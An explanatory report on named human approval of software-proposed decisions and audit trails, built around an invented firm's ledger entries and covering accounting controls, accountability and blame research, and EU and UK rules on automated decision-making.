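# Named human approval of automated decisions, and audit trails when approvals are wrong

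## What are a named approval and an audit trail?

A named approval is a recorded act by which an identifiable person authorises a proposed decision, or a defined batch of them, before it takes effect. An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which someone who was not present can reconstruct how a decision was made. Businesses had both long before computers, as initialled vouchers and bound ledgers. Software now drafts many of the decisions that clerks used to draft, such as which account a bill belongs to, whether a payment should go out, or whether an insurer should refuse a claim. Many organisations use these drafts but require a named person to approve them first.

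Accounting is the clearest example of this arrangement. A company's general ledger is its master record of what it owns, owes, earns and spends. Every change to the ledger is a journal entry, in which total debits equal total credits. Posting an entry adds it to the ledger and changes the balances. A machine-proposed entry is one that software drafts. It has no effect until a person approves it or the system posts it.

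The rest of this report uses Calder Fittings, an invented maker of pipe parts, as its running example. The firm's software proposes 10,000 ledger entries a month, and one named person, Helen Brandt, approves them all. She is the controller, the executive in charge of the firm's accounts. A month of 21 eight-hour working days has 10,080 minutes, so Brandt would have about one minute per entry if she did nothing else.

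### One invoice, from arrival to audit

In early March a supplier emails Calder a $12,000 invoice for a year's maintenance on Calder's presses, starting on 1 March. Calder's intake software stores the file, the sender's address and the time of arrival, then extracts the supplier, the date and the amount. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to keep a confidence score for each field that software extracts, together with the file, its version and the method of capture. COSO, a private US body whose internal control framework is a standard reference for company accounts, commissioned the guidance. The supplier could have sent a false bill, and anyone at Calder with administrator rights over the document store could swap the file.

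The software then drafts an entry that debits repairs and maintenance $12,000 and credits accounts payable, which is what the firm owes its suppliers, the same amount. The decision record, the part of the audit trail that covers this one decision, should now hold the draft and whatever produced it. Emett and colleagues list the prompts, inputs, outputs, source references, model and configuration versions and any confidence scores. Whoever sets the software's rules can change the outcome at this stage without ever touching the entry, and so can the vendor, by updating the model.

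The draft enters Brandt's queue. She could override it by rejecting or amending it, but she approves it. The system records her user ID, the time and the entry she approved. An ordinary approval log would not show whether she opened the invoice, and anyone with her password could have created the same record.

The entry posts as number 48213 and the two balances change. The accounting software then prevents ordinary users from editing the entry. A database administrator may still be able to bypass the software and alter the stored figures. Cryptographic protection of records addresses this weakness.

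At the end of the month, a clerk reconciles the account by comparing the amount Calder's ledger shows as owed to the supplier with the supplier's statement. The clerk could falsify the working papers, but the statement comes from outside the firm. Both show $12,000, so the clerk logs a match, but the entry is wrong. Eleven of the twelve months of maintenance have not happened yet, so $11,000 belongs in an asset account for prepaid expenses and only $1,000 in March's costs. The reconciliation could not have caught the mistake because the supplier's statement doesn't show which accounts Calder used. Calder discovers the mistake when an analyst asks why repairs are $11,000 over budget.

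Emett and colleagues describe a similar case. A generative AI process estimated a company's unbilled expenses from past invoices and missed a supplier's switch from monthly to quarterly billing. Month-end variance analysis, the same kind of comparison with expected figures, revealed the missing expense, but the close took longer and the company had to make an adjustment the following month.

Later still, the outside auditors may choose entry 48213 for a walkthrough. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, describes how the auditor follows one transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the financial records, using the same documents and technology as the company's staff. The auditor usually also questions people, watches them work, inspects documents and repeats some of the controls. The auditors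 should have read-only access to everything. If Calder kept no copy of the original invoice, or no note of which software version drafted the entry, they cannot reconstruct that step.

### Correcting an entry without deleting it

An accountant at Calder corrects entry 48213 by preparing two new entries and leaving the original in place. The first is a reversing entry, which has the same accounts and amounts with the debits and credits swapped, and the second is the correct entry. Both go through approval like any other entry.

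| Entry | Repairs and maintenance | Prepaid expenses | Accounts payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48213 (wrong) | debit $12,000 | none | credit $12,000 |
| Reversing entry | credit $12,000 | none | debit $12,000 |
| Correct entry | debit $1,000 | debit $11,000 | credit $12,000 |
| Net effect | debit $1,000 | debit $11,000 | credit $12,000 |

Deleting the wrong entry and posting the right one would leave the same balances as a reversal, but a reversal also keeps a record of the mistake, who approved it, when somebody noticed it and who corrected it. Other records may also depend on the original entry by the time somebody corrects it. If a manager received a cost report on 28 March that included the $12,000, deleting the entry would leave that report without support in the ledger.

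Keeping wrong entries on the record also guards against fraud. If entries could be erased, someone could post a false one, take the money and then delete the evidence. Bookkeepers who worked on paper ruled a line through a wrong figure and left it legible for much the same reason.

Reversals are useful in bulk as well. Emett and colleagues suggest that firms track error and reversal trends in automated postings, and a firm that deleted its mistakes would have no such trend to track. (Accountants also use "reversing entry" for the routine cancelling of a month-end estimate at the start of the next month, which corrects nothing, so a count of mistakes has to leave those out.)

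### Where the rule comes from

Named approval comes from segregation of duties, the practice of dividing a transaction among several people so that nobody can both commit an error or a fraud and hide it. Usually, different people authorise the transaction, record it, and hold the money or goods. A clerk who can both add a supplier to the system and approve that supplier's bills can invent a supplier and pay himself. If the firm gives those two powers to different people, the clerk would need an accomplice to steal this way.

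Banks apply the idea to single transactions. One employee enters a transfer and another releases it, and the system blocks the same login from doing both. Bankers call this "maker-checker" or "four eyes". In a stricter version, the second employee retypes the amount and account number without seeing the first employee's figures, so a match is evidence that the figures are right.

When software proposes an entry, it acts as the maker. BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, an audit firm's advice to controllers, compares three ways of getting from an invoice to a posted entry. Traditionally, one person prepares the entry and another posts it. If AI drafts the entry but a preparer still reviews and submits it before the reviewer posts it, there are effectively four eyes on it, and BDO thinks the usual audit approach may often still be enough. If AI both drafts and submits the entry, and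 a single reviewer posts it, BDO considers the technology to have taken over the preparer's role and expects that auditors may need to examine it more closely. Calder works in this last way, so Brandt is the only person who sees entry 48213 before it posts.

Whether that is a loss depends on the second person's purpose. Software has no bank account to divert money into, so Brandt has less to do to guard against theft by the preparer. But an employee who can both change the software's rules and approve its output again controls both halves of the transaction, though less visibly than the clerk with the invented supplier. Emett and colleagues therefore tell firms to separate the ability to configure AI settings from the authority to approve or review the output. At Calder, that would bar Brandt from editing the rules the software uses to pick accounts.

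Replacing a human preparer with a model weakens approval more as a guard against honest mistakes, because a human preparer has read the invoice and can answer questions about it. Sampath (2026), in *When AI Writes the Number, Who Has a Reasonable Basis to Certify*, makes this point about the officers who sign a company's accounts. They used to depend on a chain of people who could each explain their own judgement, and a model leaves a gap in that chain.

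### Before, during and after

In approval before the event, each item or batch waits for a person to approve it. In monitoring during the event, items go through on their own while people watch measurements of the process and step in when one crosses a limit. In checking after the event, people test finished items, either a sample or all of them.

Real systems mix the three. Emett and colleagues describe a reconciliation agent, a program that matches records and posts the result. It posts automatically only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. It sends everything else to a queue for human review. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the firm then samples the postings that follow. The association Financial Executives International (FEI, 2026) likewise lists human review as one of four controls that companies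 can use alone or together. The others are testing the system on data with known answers, comparing its output with that of an independent model, and monitoring its output for anomalies.

What the audit trail must contain depends on the timing of the review. Crowe's *AI for ICFR* (2026), an accounting firm's analysis of internal control over financial reporting, pairs approval before use with evidence such as a reviewer's sign-off, a repeat of the work or documented corroboration. For a monitored process, Crowe looks for exception logs, a history of how staff tuned the system and proof that they dealt with alerts in time. The firm would keep prior approval for areas that need considerable judgement or affect public disclosures, and use monitoring for high-volume work with well-defined rules. Calder's 10,000 entries a month surely include both kinds of work.

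Checks made after approval have become more thorough. Auditors long worked from samples of journal entries, but in the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member describes audit firms using AI tools to assess all of them. Such a check could cover every entry Brandt approved, but it would come after the entries had taken effect. How much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo them.

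A mistaken payment is harder to undo than a wrong ledger entry because the money is already in somebody else's account. Sampath describes a client whose automated approval system passed payments that met every threshold rule but were based on wrong data, overpaying some vendors and underpaying others. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed firm, and it gives no amounts, but the mechanism is easy to follow. The system checked each payment against the rules and never checked the data. A treasurer who released the same payments after seeing only that they had passed the rules would have let the errors through too.

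In health insurance, software may recommend paying or refusing a claim, and an examiner signs the decision. The insurer can reverse a wrongful refusal, but the patient may have gone without treatment in the meantime. In a hospital, prescribing software suggests a dose, a doctor signs the order and a pharmacist checks it. Staff correct the medical record much as accountants correct a ledger, by adding a dated amendment and leaving the original, but they can't correct a dose the patient has already taken in this way.

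Software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, fit the same pattern. A coding agent proposes a change to a program, an engineer approves it, and the version-control system stores the change under both names. If the change proves faulty, the engineer can "revert" it by adding a new change that cancels the old one, much as a reversing entry does. The engineer cannot revert an email that the agent has already sent to customers.

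### A review or a signature

Auditors have long doubted that an approver's name is enough on its own. In 2013, the PCAOB staff wrote that proof that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. They were writing about managers' reviews, such as monthly comparisons of results with budget, well before generative AI, but their tests still apply fairly easily. They asked whether a review aims to find misstatements or merely to explain differences, how detailed the figures under review are, and how consistently the reviewer does the work. They also warned auditors against inferring that a control is effective because no misstatement has turned up. A year without a discovered error at Calder would not show that Brandt's approvals catch anything, because the software might have been right all year or the errors might still be in the ledger.

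US securities regulators have so far kept to general principles on AI. In June 2026 Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that the field was moving too fast for prescriptive guidance and that reminders were more likely (Ho, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, 2026). In December the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement titled "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting ..." (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to a report on the statement in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), existing law and control frameworks continue to apply, and a company's management keeps final responsibility for its financial statements and cannot pass it to a technology supplier.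 The report mentions no requirement that a person approve each entry.

In COSO's more concrete guidance, Emett and colleagues ask whether management *relies* on the AI, meaning that it depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. In their example of reliance, which is close to Calder's practice, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents and management approves the posting from the AI's output alone. In their example without reliance, AI suggests the matches, but a responsible person repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items and documents the review. If management relies on the AI, the company must be able to produce the prompt, configuration and model version, a clear rationale for its sampling, a record of how it resolved exceptions, and enough retained evidence to support the control. The software is then in effect part of the control,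 so the company must still show that the software works even when a person has signed the approval.

The software's summary of entry 48213 showed the right supplier and amount, so Brandt could not have found the error by studying it. She needed the service dates, which were on the invoice. Opening every invoice is not feasible at a minute each, and COSO's example of non-reliance allows a sample without setting a minimum size. If Brandt reworked 200 entries a month from the original documents, at five minutes each, it would take her nearly 17 hours, and the other 9,800 approvals would still rely only on the software's output.

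## Why must the approver be an identifiable person?

Brandt's name goes on every approval, although for most of them she has seen only the software's output. Organisations usually say they require a name for accountability. In a much-cited definition from 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their actions, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At Calder the actor is Brandt, and the forum might be the chief executive, the board's audit committee or the outside auditors.

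Being accountable for a decision differs from being responsible for a task. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, treats responsibility as the duty to complete a task and accountability as the obligation to explain and justify the decision. Calder has given software the task of drafting entries. According to the accountability argument, it cannot give software the obligation as well:

1. When a decision affects other people, someone must be able to explain it, face judgement for it and bear the consequences if it was wrong.
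2. Software cannot do this.
3. Therefore a person must stand behind each decision that software proposes.

A person could "stand behind" automated decisions by approving each one before it takes effect, or by answering for the system that makes them. The premises show only that somebody must be answerable, so a firm that wants a person to approve every entry needs a further reason.

The second premise is also open to dispute. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that companies monitor software more closely than they monitor people and find its bad behaviour easier to correct. On this view, people who call computers unaccountable mean that nobody can punish a computer socially, and punishment is only a means to an end. This is a fair point about correcting behaviour. A language model can also explain a ledger entry on request, though the explanation may not match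 the process that produced the entry. But software cannot pay compensation or lose a professional licence. Somebody also has to decide whether to withdraw a faulty version, and Bovens's forum would want to question that person.

### The line attributed to IBM

The best-known statement of the argument is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". It comes from a page that people usually attribute to IBM and date to 1979.

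Nobody has found the original. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a Twitter user called bumblebike, who posted it in February 2017 (on the 17th, according to Book and Sword's 2023 *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility*) and described it as internal IBM training material. The user later wrote that a flood destroyed the page in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and didn't find it, but this may mean little because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive.

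Descriptions of the source have varied since. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, calls it a slide from a presentation. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website, credits an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". IBM's use of the quotation is weak confirmation because its archivist could not find the document.

The photograph itself provides better evidence. Contributors to the forum Metabunk reproduce text that shows through from the back of the page, under the heading "The computer mandate". In it, the computer's responsibility is to perform as the programmer directed, and its accountability is "none whatsoever". A list of "travesties" includes "computer as manager" and "computer as God". A hoaxer would have had little reason to prepare all this for the back of a page, so the line probably does come from a real training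 handout, though nothing suggests that it was ever IBM policy.

One Metabunk contributor rejects the line, arguing that whoever delegated authority to the computer is certainly accountable. The numbered argument has the same gap. A manager who lets software post entries has made a management decision and can answer for it, even if nobody looks at each entry.

### Five purposes of a name

Whether one answerable manager is enough depends on the purpose of naming an approver. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people watch how the system performs over many cases and retrain or redesign it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Of these layers, only real-time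 oversight could require a person at each decision. Naming an approver serves at least five purposes, some of which have little to do with real-time oversight.

The most obvious purpose is catching errors. This doesn't strictly require a name, because a check can catch an error whether or not anyone records who did the checking. Whether people check harder when they must answer for the result is an empirical question, which a later section covers. The check doesn't always require a person either. A second program that compared the service dates on invoices with the accounts in the draft entries could have caught the mistake in entry 48213. The case for having a person at each decision is strongest when a mistake is hard to undo and no other test would find it in time.

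A name may also identify someone who can give reasons. A patient whose insurer has refused a claim wants to know why it refused that claim, not how its software usually works. However, the person who approved a decision can't always explain it. Brandt could say of entry 48213 only that the supplier and the amount looked right, while a colleague with the full decision record could explain the entry better without having approved it. But decisions that depend on judging somebody's particular circumstances do need a person each time, because if nobody made that judgement at the time, nobody can honestly supply it afterwards.

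Naming the approver is also meant to deter carelessness, but the threat of consequences can only influence someone who is able to take more care. Brandt cannot open every invoice, however much she fears for her job. The vendor's engineers can test an update before releasing it, and the executive who set Brandt's workload can change it. Calder would deter carelessness better by naming the people who release updates and set workloads than by relying on Brandt's approvals.

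Legal authority is different because the person's act may be what makes the decision valid. A criminal sentence has force because a judge imposed it, and a better-informed stranger could not take the judge's place. When the law reserves a decision for an office-holder, that person must make it every time. Companies can delegate more freely. A board can authorise a controller to approve accounting entries, and the controller can often approve a defined batch of routine entries at once.

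Finally, people affected by a decision need to be able to reach someone who can review it and change it. The approver's name in Calder's approval log doesn't help a supplier with an unpaid bill if the supplier never sees it. One contact for the whole system can handle these requests, and perhaps should be someone other than the approver, who has a reason to defend the original decision.

### Responsibility gaps and many hands

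Making one person answerable for a whole system raises a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally blame the user or the maker of a machine because one of them could predict and control what it would do. A machine that learns from experience may do harm that neither could have predicted, and then neither seems to deserve the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for cases in which opaque software and a complicated organisation together hide who is responsible.

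In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Many programmers and executives helped develop the machine, and their number obscured the responsibility of the key individuals.

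Entry 48213 has both problems on a small scale. The vendor's model assigned it to the wrong account, an error the vendor may not have been able to foresee. Somebody at Calder configured the software, somebody else decided that one person could approve every entry, and Brandt approved this one. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that shared accountability often leads to no accountability.

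Named approval avoids that outcome by settling in advance who will answer for a decision. A firm can reasonably hold the named person answerable even when they are not at fault. A ship's captain, for example, accepts responsibility for much that happens out of sight as part of the post. The arrangement is easiest to defend if the person took the role knowing its terms and has the power to change how the work is done, as a captain can change the watch or stay in port. Calder's arrangement is harder to defend if Brandt can't reduce the volume, change the software or stop it, because she would then answer for work she has no power to change.

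### Blame without control

Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

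Operators do not always take the blame. In the Therac-25 accidents, it fell on the software and the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed for failures they had little control over in the first days after a well-publicised accident. An approval log increases that risk because it identifies a person immediately, while finding out why the software went wrong may take months.

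Experiments on how the public assigns blame give mixed support to Elish. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one.

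*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) found something closer to the opposite. In the study, 300 adults each read one of three versions of a story about a legal decision that turned out badly. When the AI had only searched and organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. When the AI had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, that rating fell to 3.87, while the AI's own rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The stories changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It does suggest that observers blame a reviewer less when the reviewer has little control. However, participants shifted blame to the AI, which cannot bear any consequences, and the study did not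 ask about the AI's vendor or the reviewer's employer.

These results may be compatible. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people, in which blame depended on whether a norm had been broken, by either a human or a machine. A driver has a well-known duty to watch the road, while the reviewer in Liu and Li's third story had a much narrower job and mostly did it. If this explanation is right, Brandt's exposure to blame depends on what Calder has told everyone her approval means. "I have checked this entry" is a far easier promise to break than "I saw no obvious problem in the summary".

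An approver usually has more to fear from a manager than from the public. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied people who watch someone else work with a machine, as a manager might. They define the user's share of responsibility as

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the user's action and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the entropy of the actions, a measure of how uncertain they are, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines what the user does, and 1 if it makes no difference. Suppose Calder's software marked half its entries "post" and half "query", and Brandt departed from one mark in a hundred of each kind. Her share would be about 8%. The formula does not measure whether a contribution was any good.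 Someone who ignored the machine and guessed would score 100%.

Douer and Meyer put 60 engineering students into pairs. One student sorted items into intact and defective with the help of an alert system, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair used two systems. One detected 87% of defects and wrongly flagged 13% of intact items. The other detected 69% and wrongly flagged 31%, which was no better than the student working alone. With the better system, a user following the best strategy would have had a 12% share of the responsibility. The actual share was 49%, because users trusted the system too little.

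Users and observers both recognised that the user contributed less with the better system, but observers saw a smaller difference. On a seven-point scale, users rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor system and 2.5 with the good one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. So observers rated the user's contribution higher than users did only when the system was good. Douer and Meyer had also predicted that observers would hold users too responsible for bad outcomes, but they found support for this only with the poor system, and mainly among observers who saw that system first. In an earlier study of a factory control room, however, managers did hold operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the formula justified. A manager who has never worked through Brandt's queue could easily make the same mistake.

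Approvers may feel less responsible than their managers think they are, though apparently only in some conditions. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flight videos. Each time the drone got into difficulty, and six actions appeared. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one, but it never removed the correct action. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have at least one crash to judge.

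Participants felt less morally responsible only when a single action remained; those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, so the responsibility that the single-option group disclaimed did not pass to the developer. Limiting the choice to two actions produced no detectable gain in accuracy or safety. Removing the choice improved both, but it also weakened participants' sense of responsibility.

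The single-option group could still reject the AI's suggestion, as Brandt can. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in under 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and warn designers against offering such choices to make overseers feel responsible. Brandt has a real choice about amending an entry when she has the invoice open, but the summary alone gives her little basis for doing anything except approving. The participants were not drone experts and nothing real was at stake, so a professional might feel more responsible than they did.

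The best reply to Elish is that decisions still need a named person, and crumple zones are a reason to choose that person carefully. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that the burden should fall on the executives and technologists who run the system and design the review. Calder could follow this advice and still require Brandt's approval. Brandt would answer for what she could see and change, and a named owner of the software would answer for its error rate and her workload.

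### Oversight as an excuse

A more radical objection is that approval rules keep bad systems in use. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt. Agencies and vendors can then praise the algorithm's successes while blaming its failures on the operator. For example, Austria's public employment service promoted its job-seeker assessment algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" for human staff when critics attacked it.

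Green also sees a contradiction in the idea of software that advises but never decides. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they never do. In Green's view, an algorithm that needs frequent overrides needs improvement, and an agency that can't improve it should stop using it. Better overseers would not remove the objection to an unjust system, and might make it harder to argue that the agency should never have adopted it.

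Green's argument is strong against anyone who offers human approval as a substitute for showing that the software works. It is weaker against approval itself, which Green does not want governments simply to remove. Green proposes that an agency first justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight is effective, and then obtain public approval before using it. A company could adapt this by making the executive who buys the software sign a similar justification. Green also gives only examples as evidence that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, and doesn't compare how often agencies adopt bad algorithms with and without such rules.

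Brandt can check a ledger entry by opening the invoice and seeing that the maintenance lasts twelve months, whereas a judge in Green's main cases has no document that shows whether a prediction about a defendant will come true. An approver with time to consult reliable evidence has a better chance of correcting the software than one who has only a hunch to weigh against a statistical forecast. But Brandt rarely has that time, and Clyde doubts that anyone in her position ever will, because an organisation with enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own would not have needed the automation.

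### Explanation against attribution

Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is a drawback to giving approvers a larger part in the decision, even though this seems the natural remedy when they are blamed for decisions they don't control. They model the software as an oracle machine, an idealised computer that can pause and ask an outside source questions, in this case a person. They call a question "real" if different answers would leave the machine with different possible results, and they don't count the power to stop the machine.

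They distinguish three set-ups by the number of real questions:

| Set-up | Real questions | In a route planner | At Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route | Brandt can only approve or reject an entry |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver picks from several routes | Brandt picks the account from a list |
| Involved interaction | More than one | The driver and the software plan the trip together | The software asks about the bill as it drafts the entry |

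In an involved interaction, Calder's software might ask a clerk whether the maintenance bill covers more than one month, then which months, and then how to treat the part not yet used. The clerk's answers would probably have prevented the error in entry 48213. The exchange would also make the entry easier to explain, because each question shows part of what the software is doing, although the workings of each step would stay hidden.

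Responsibility also becomes harder to attribute, for the same reason. If the entry still came out wrong, the fault might lie in an answer, in a misleading question or in what the software did between questions. When Brandt can only approve or reject, it is clear that her contribution was to let the entry through. But perhaps no one, including Brandt, knows why the software chose that account. Chiodo and colleagues think this trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it is unavoidable.

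Their definitions are mathematical, but they argue for the trade-off in words rather than proving it. The trade-off probably varies with the design. If the software asks the same fixed questions every time and Calder keeps the answers, an investigator can change one answer, run the software again and see whether the entry changes. In an open-ended exchange with a language model, a different early answer may lead to later questions that nobody answered, so the investigator may be unable to complete the test.

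Clear attribution can also be unfair. Chiodo and colleagues warn that blaming the human will seem most natural in simpler set-ups, where that person has the final word but may have had little influence on what went wrong. They point to British asbestos cases as a possible model. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after exposure at several employers, and nobody could establish which exposure had caused it. The courts divided liability among the employers in proportion to the exposure at each. A firm could similarly divide the blame for a bad entry among the vendor, whoever configured the software and the approver, if it had kept a record of what each did.

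## What do laws and professional rules require?

Few laws require a named person to approve each decision that software proposes. Calder's rule that Brandt approves all 10,000 entries a month is the firm's own choice. If Calder's shares trade in the United States, the law requires named people to sign for its accounts, but only once a quarter and for the accounts as a whole. Rules on decisions about people are stricter, and some require a person to look at every case.

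### Company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and report how well those controls work. Under section 906, an officer who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the certification was wilful. As controller, Brandt would normally sign the annual report but not these certifications.

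The certification depends on what the officer knows, so a chief executive who has never heard of entry 48213 commits no offence by certifying accounts that include it. But officers can't protect themselves by staying ignorant, because they also certify that they have designed controls to bring important information to their attention.

Since 1977, US securities law has required listed companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. Their controls must also give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation could be a written policy that lets software post any bill under $5,000 from an existing supplier. Calder could therefore stop asking Brandt to approve routine entries if it could show that its remaining controls work.

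### Scores and automated decisions in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that there are three exceptions, for contracts, legal authority and consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

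Human review can therefore matter at two points. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths for London's public services, makes this distinction for UK law. A review before the decision can mean that it is not solely automated, while a review afterwards is a safeguard for someone who has already received an automated decision. Article 22 doesn't require the organisation to name the reviewer in either case.

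Uber used neither kind of review, according to the Dutch data protection authority, which fined the company in August 2026. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that 171 French drivers had complained about software that suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud and permanently closed those with persistently low ratings. Uber has appealed. It told Nairametrics (*Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026) that it ended the two practices in 2021 and 2022 and that its current policies include human review.

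A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a human makes the final call. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a complaint against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the lender and the agency could each deny making an automated decision, and the applicant would have no one to question about the score.

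Under the ruling, whether Article 22 covers a score depends on how much the score influences the outcome. If poor scores nearly always lead a bank to refuse loans, the score is covered even if an employee has the power to approve a loan despite one. In February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A firm that kept only the score and the name of the employee who accepted it would struggle to provide this explanation.

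### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, decision-makers must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations that settle the question for particular kinds of case.

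The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, published a draft interpretation in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the assessment can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
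- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because the designers finish their work before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part, though it does not expressly ask for the reviewer's name.

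Brandt's work would fail this test if her queue contained job applications instead of bills. At one minute each, she could not consider the evidence behind most decisions. If she examined 200 applications thoroughly, the decisions on the other 9,800 would still be solely automated. COSO's guidance accepts a sample because its purpose is reliable accounts, and errors in a few unchecked entries may not matter to the total, but accuracy in the other decisions does not help an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects.

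The ICO found a similar problem when it questioned employers about recruitment software. Most described their tools as decision support, because a hiring manager made the selection. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study in which software marks each candidate red, amber or green and the manager can read every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, while a green candidate in the same round may have had a proper review.

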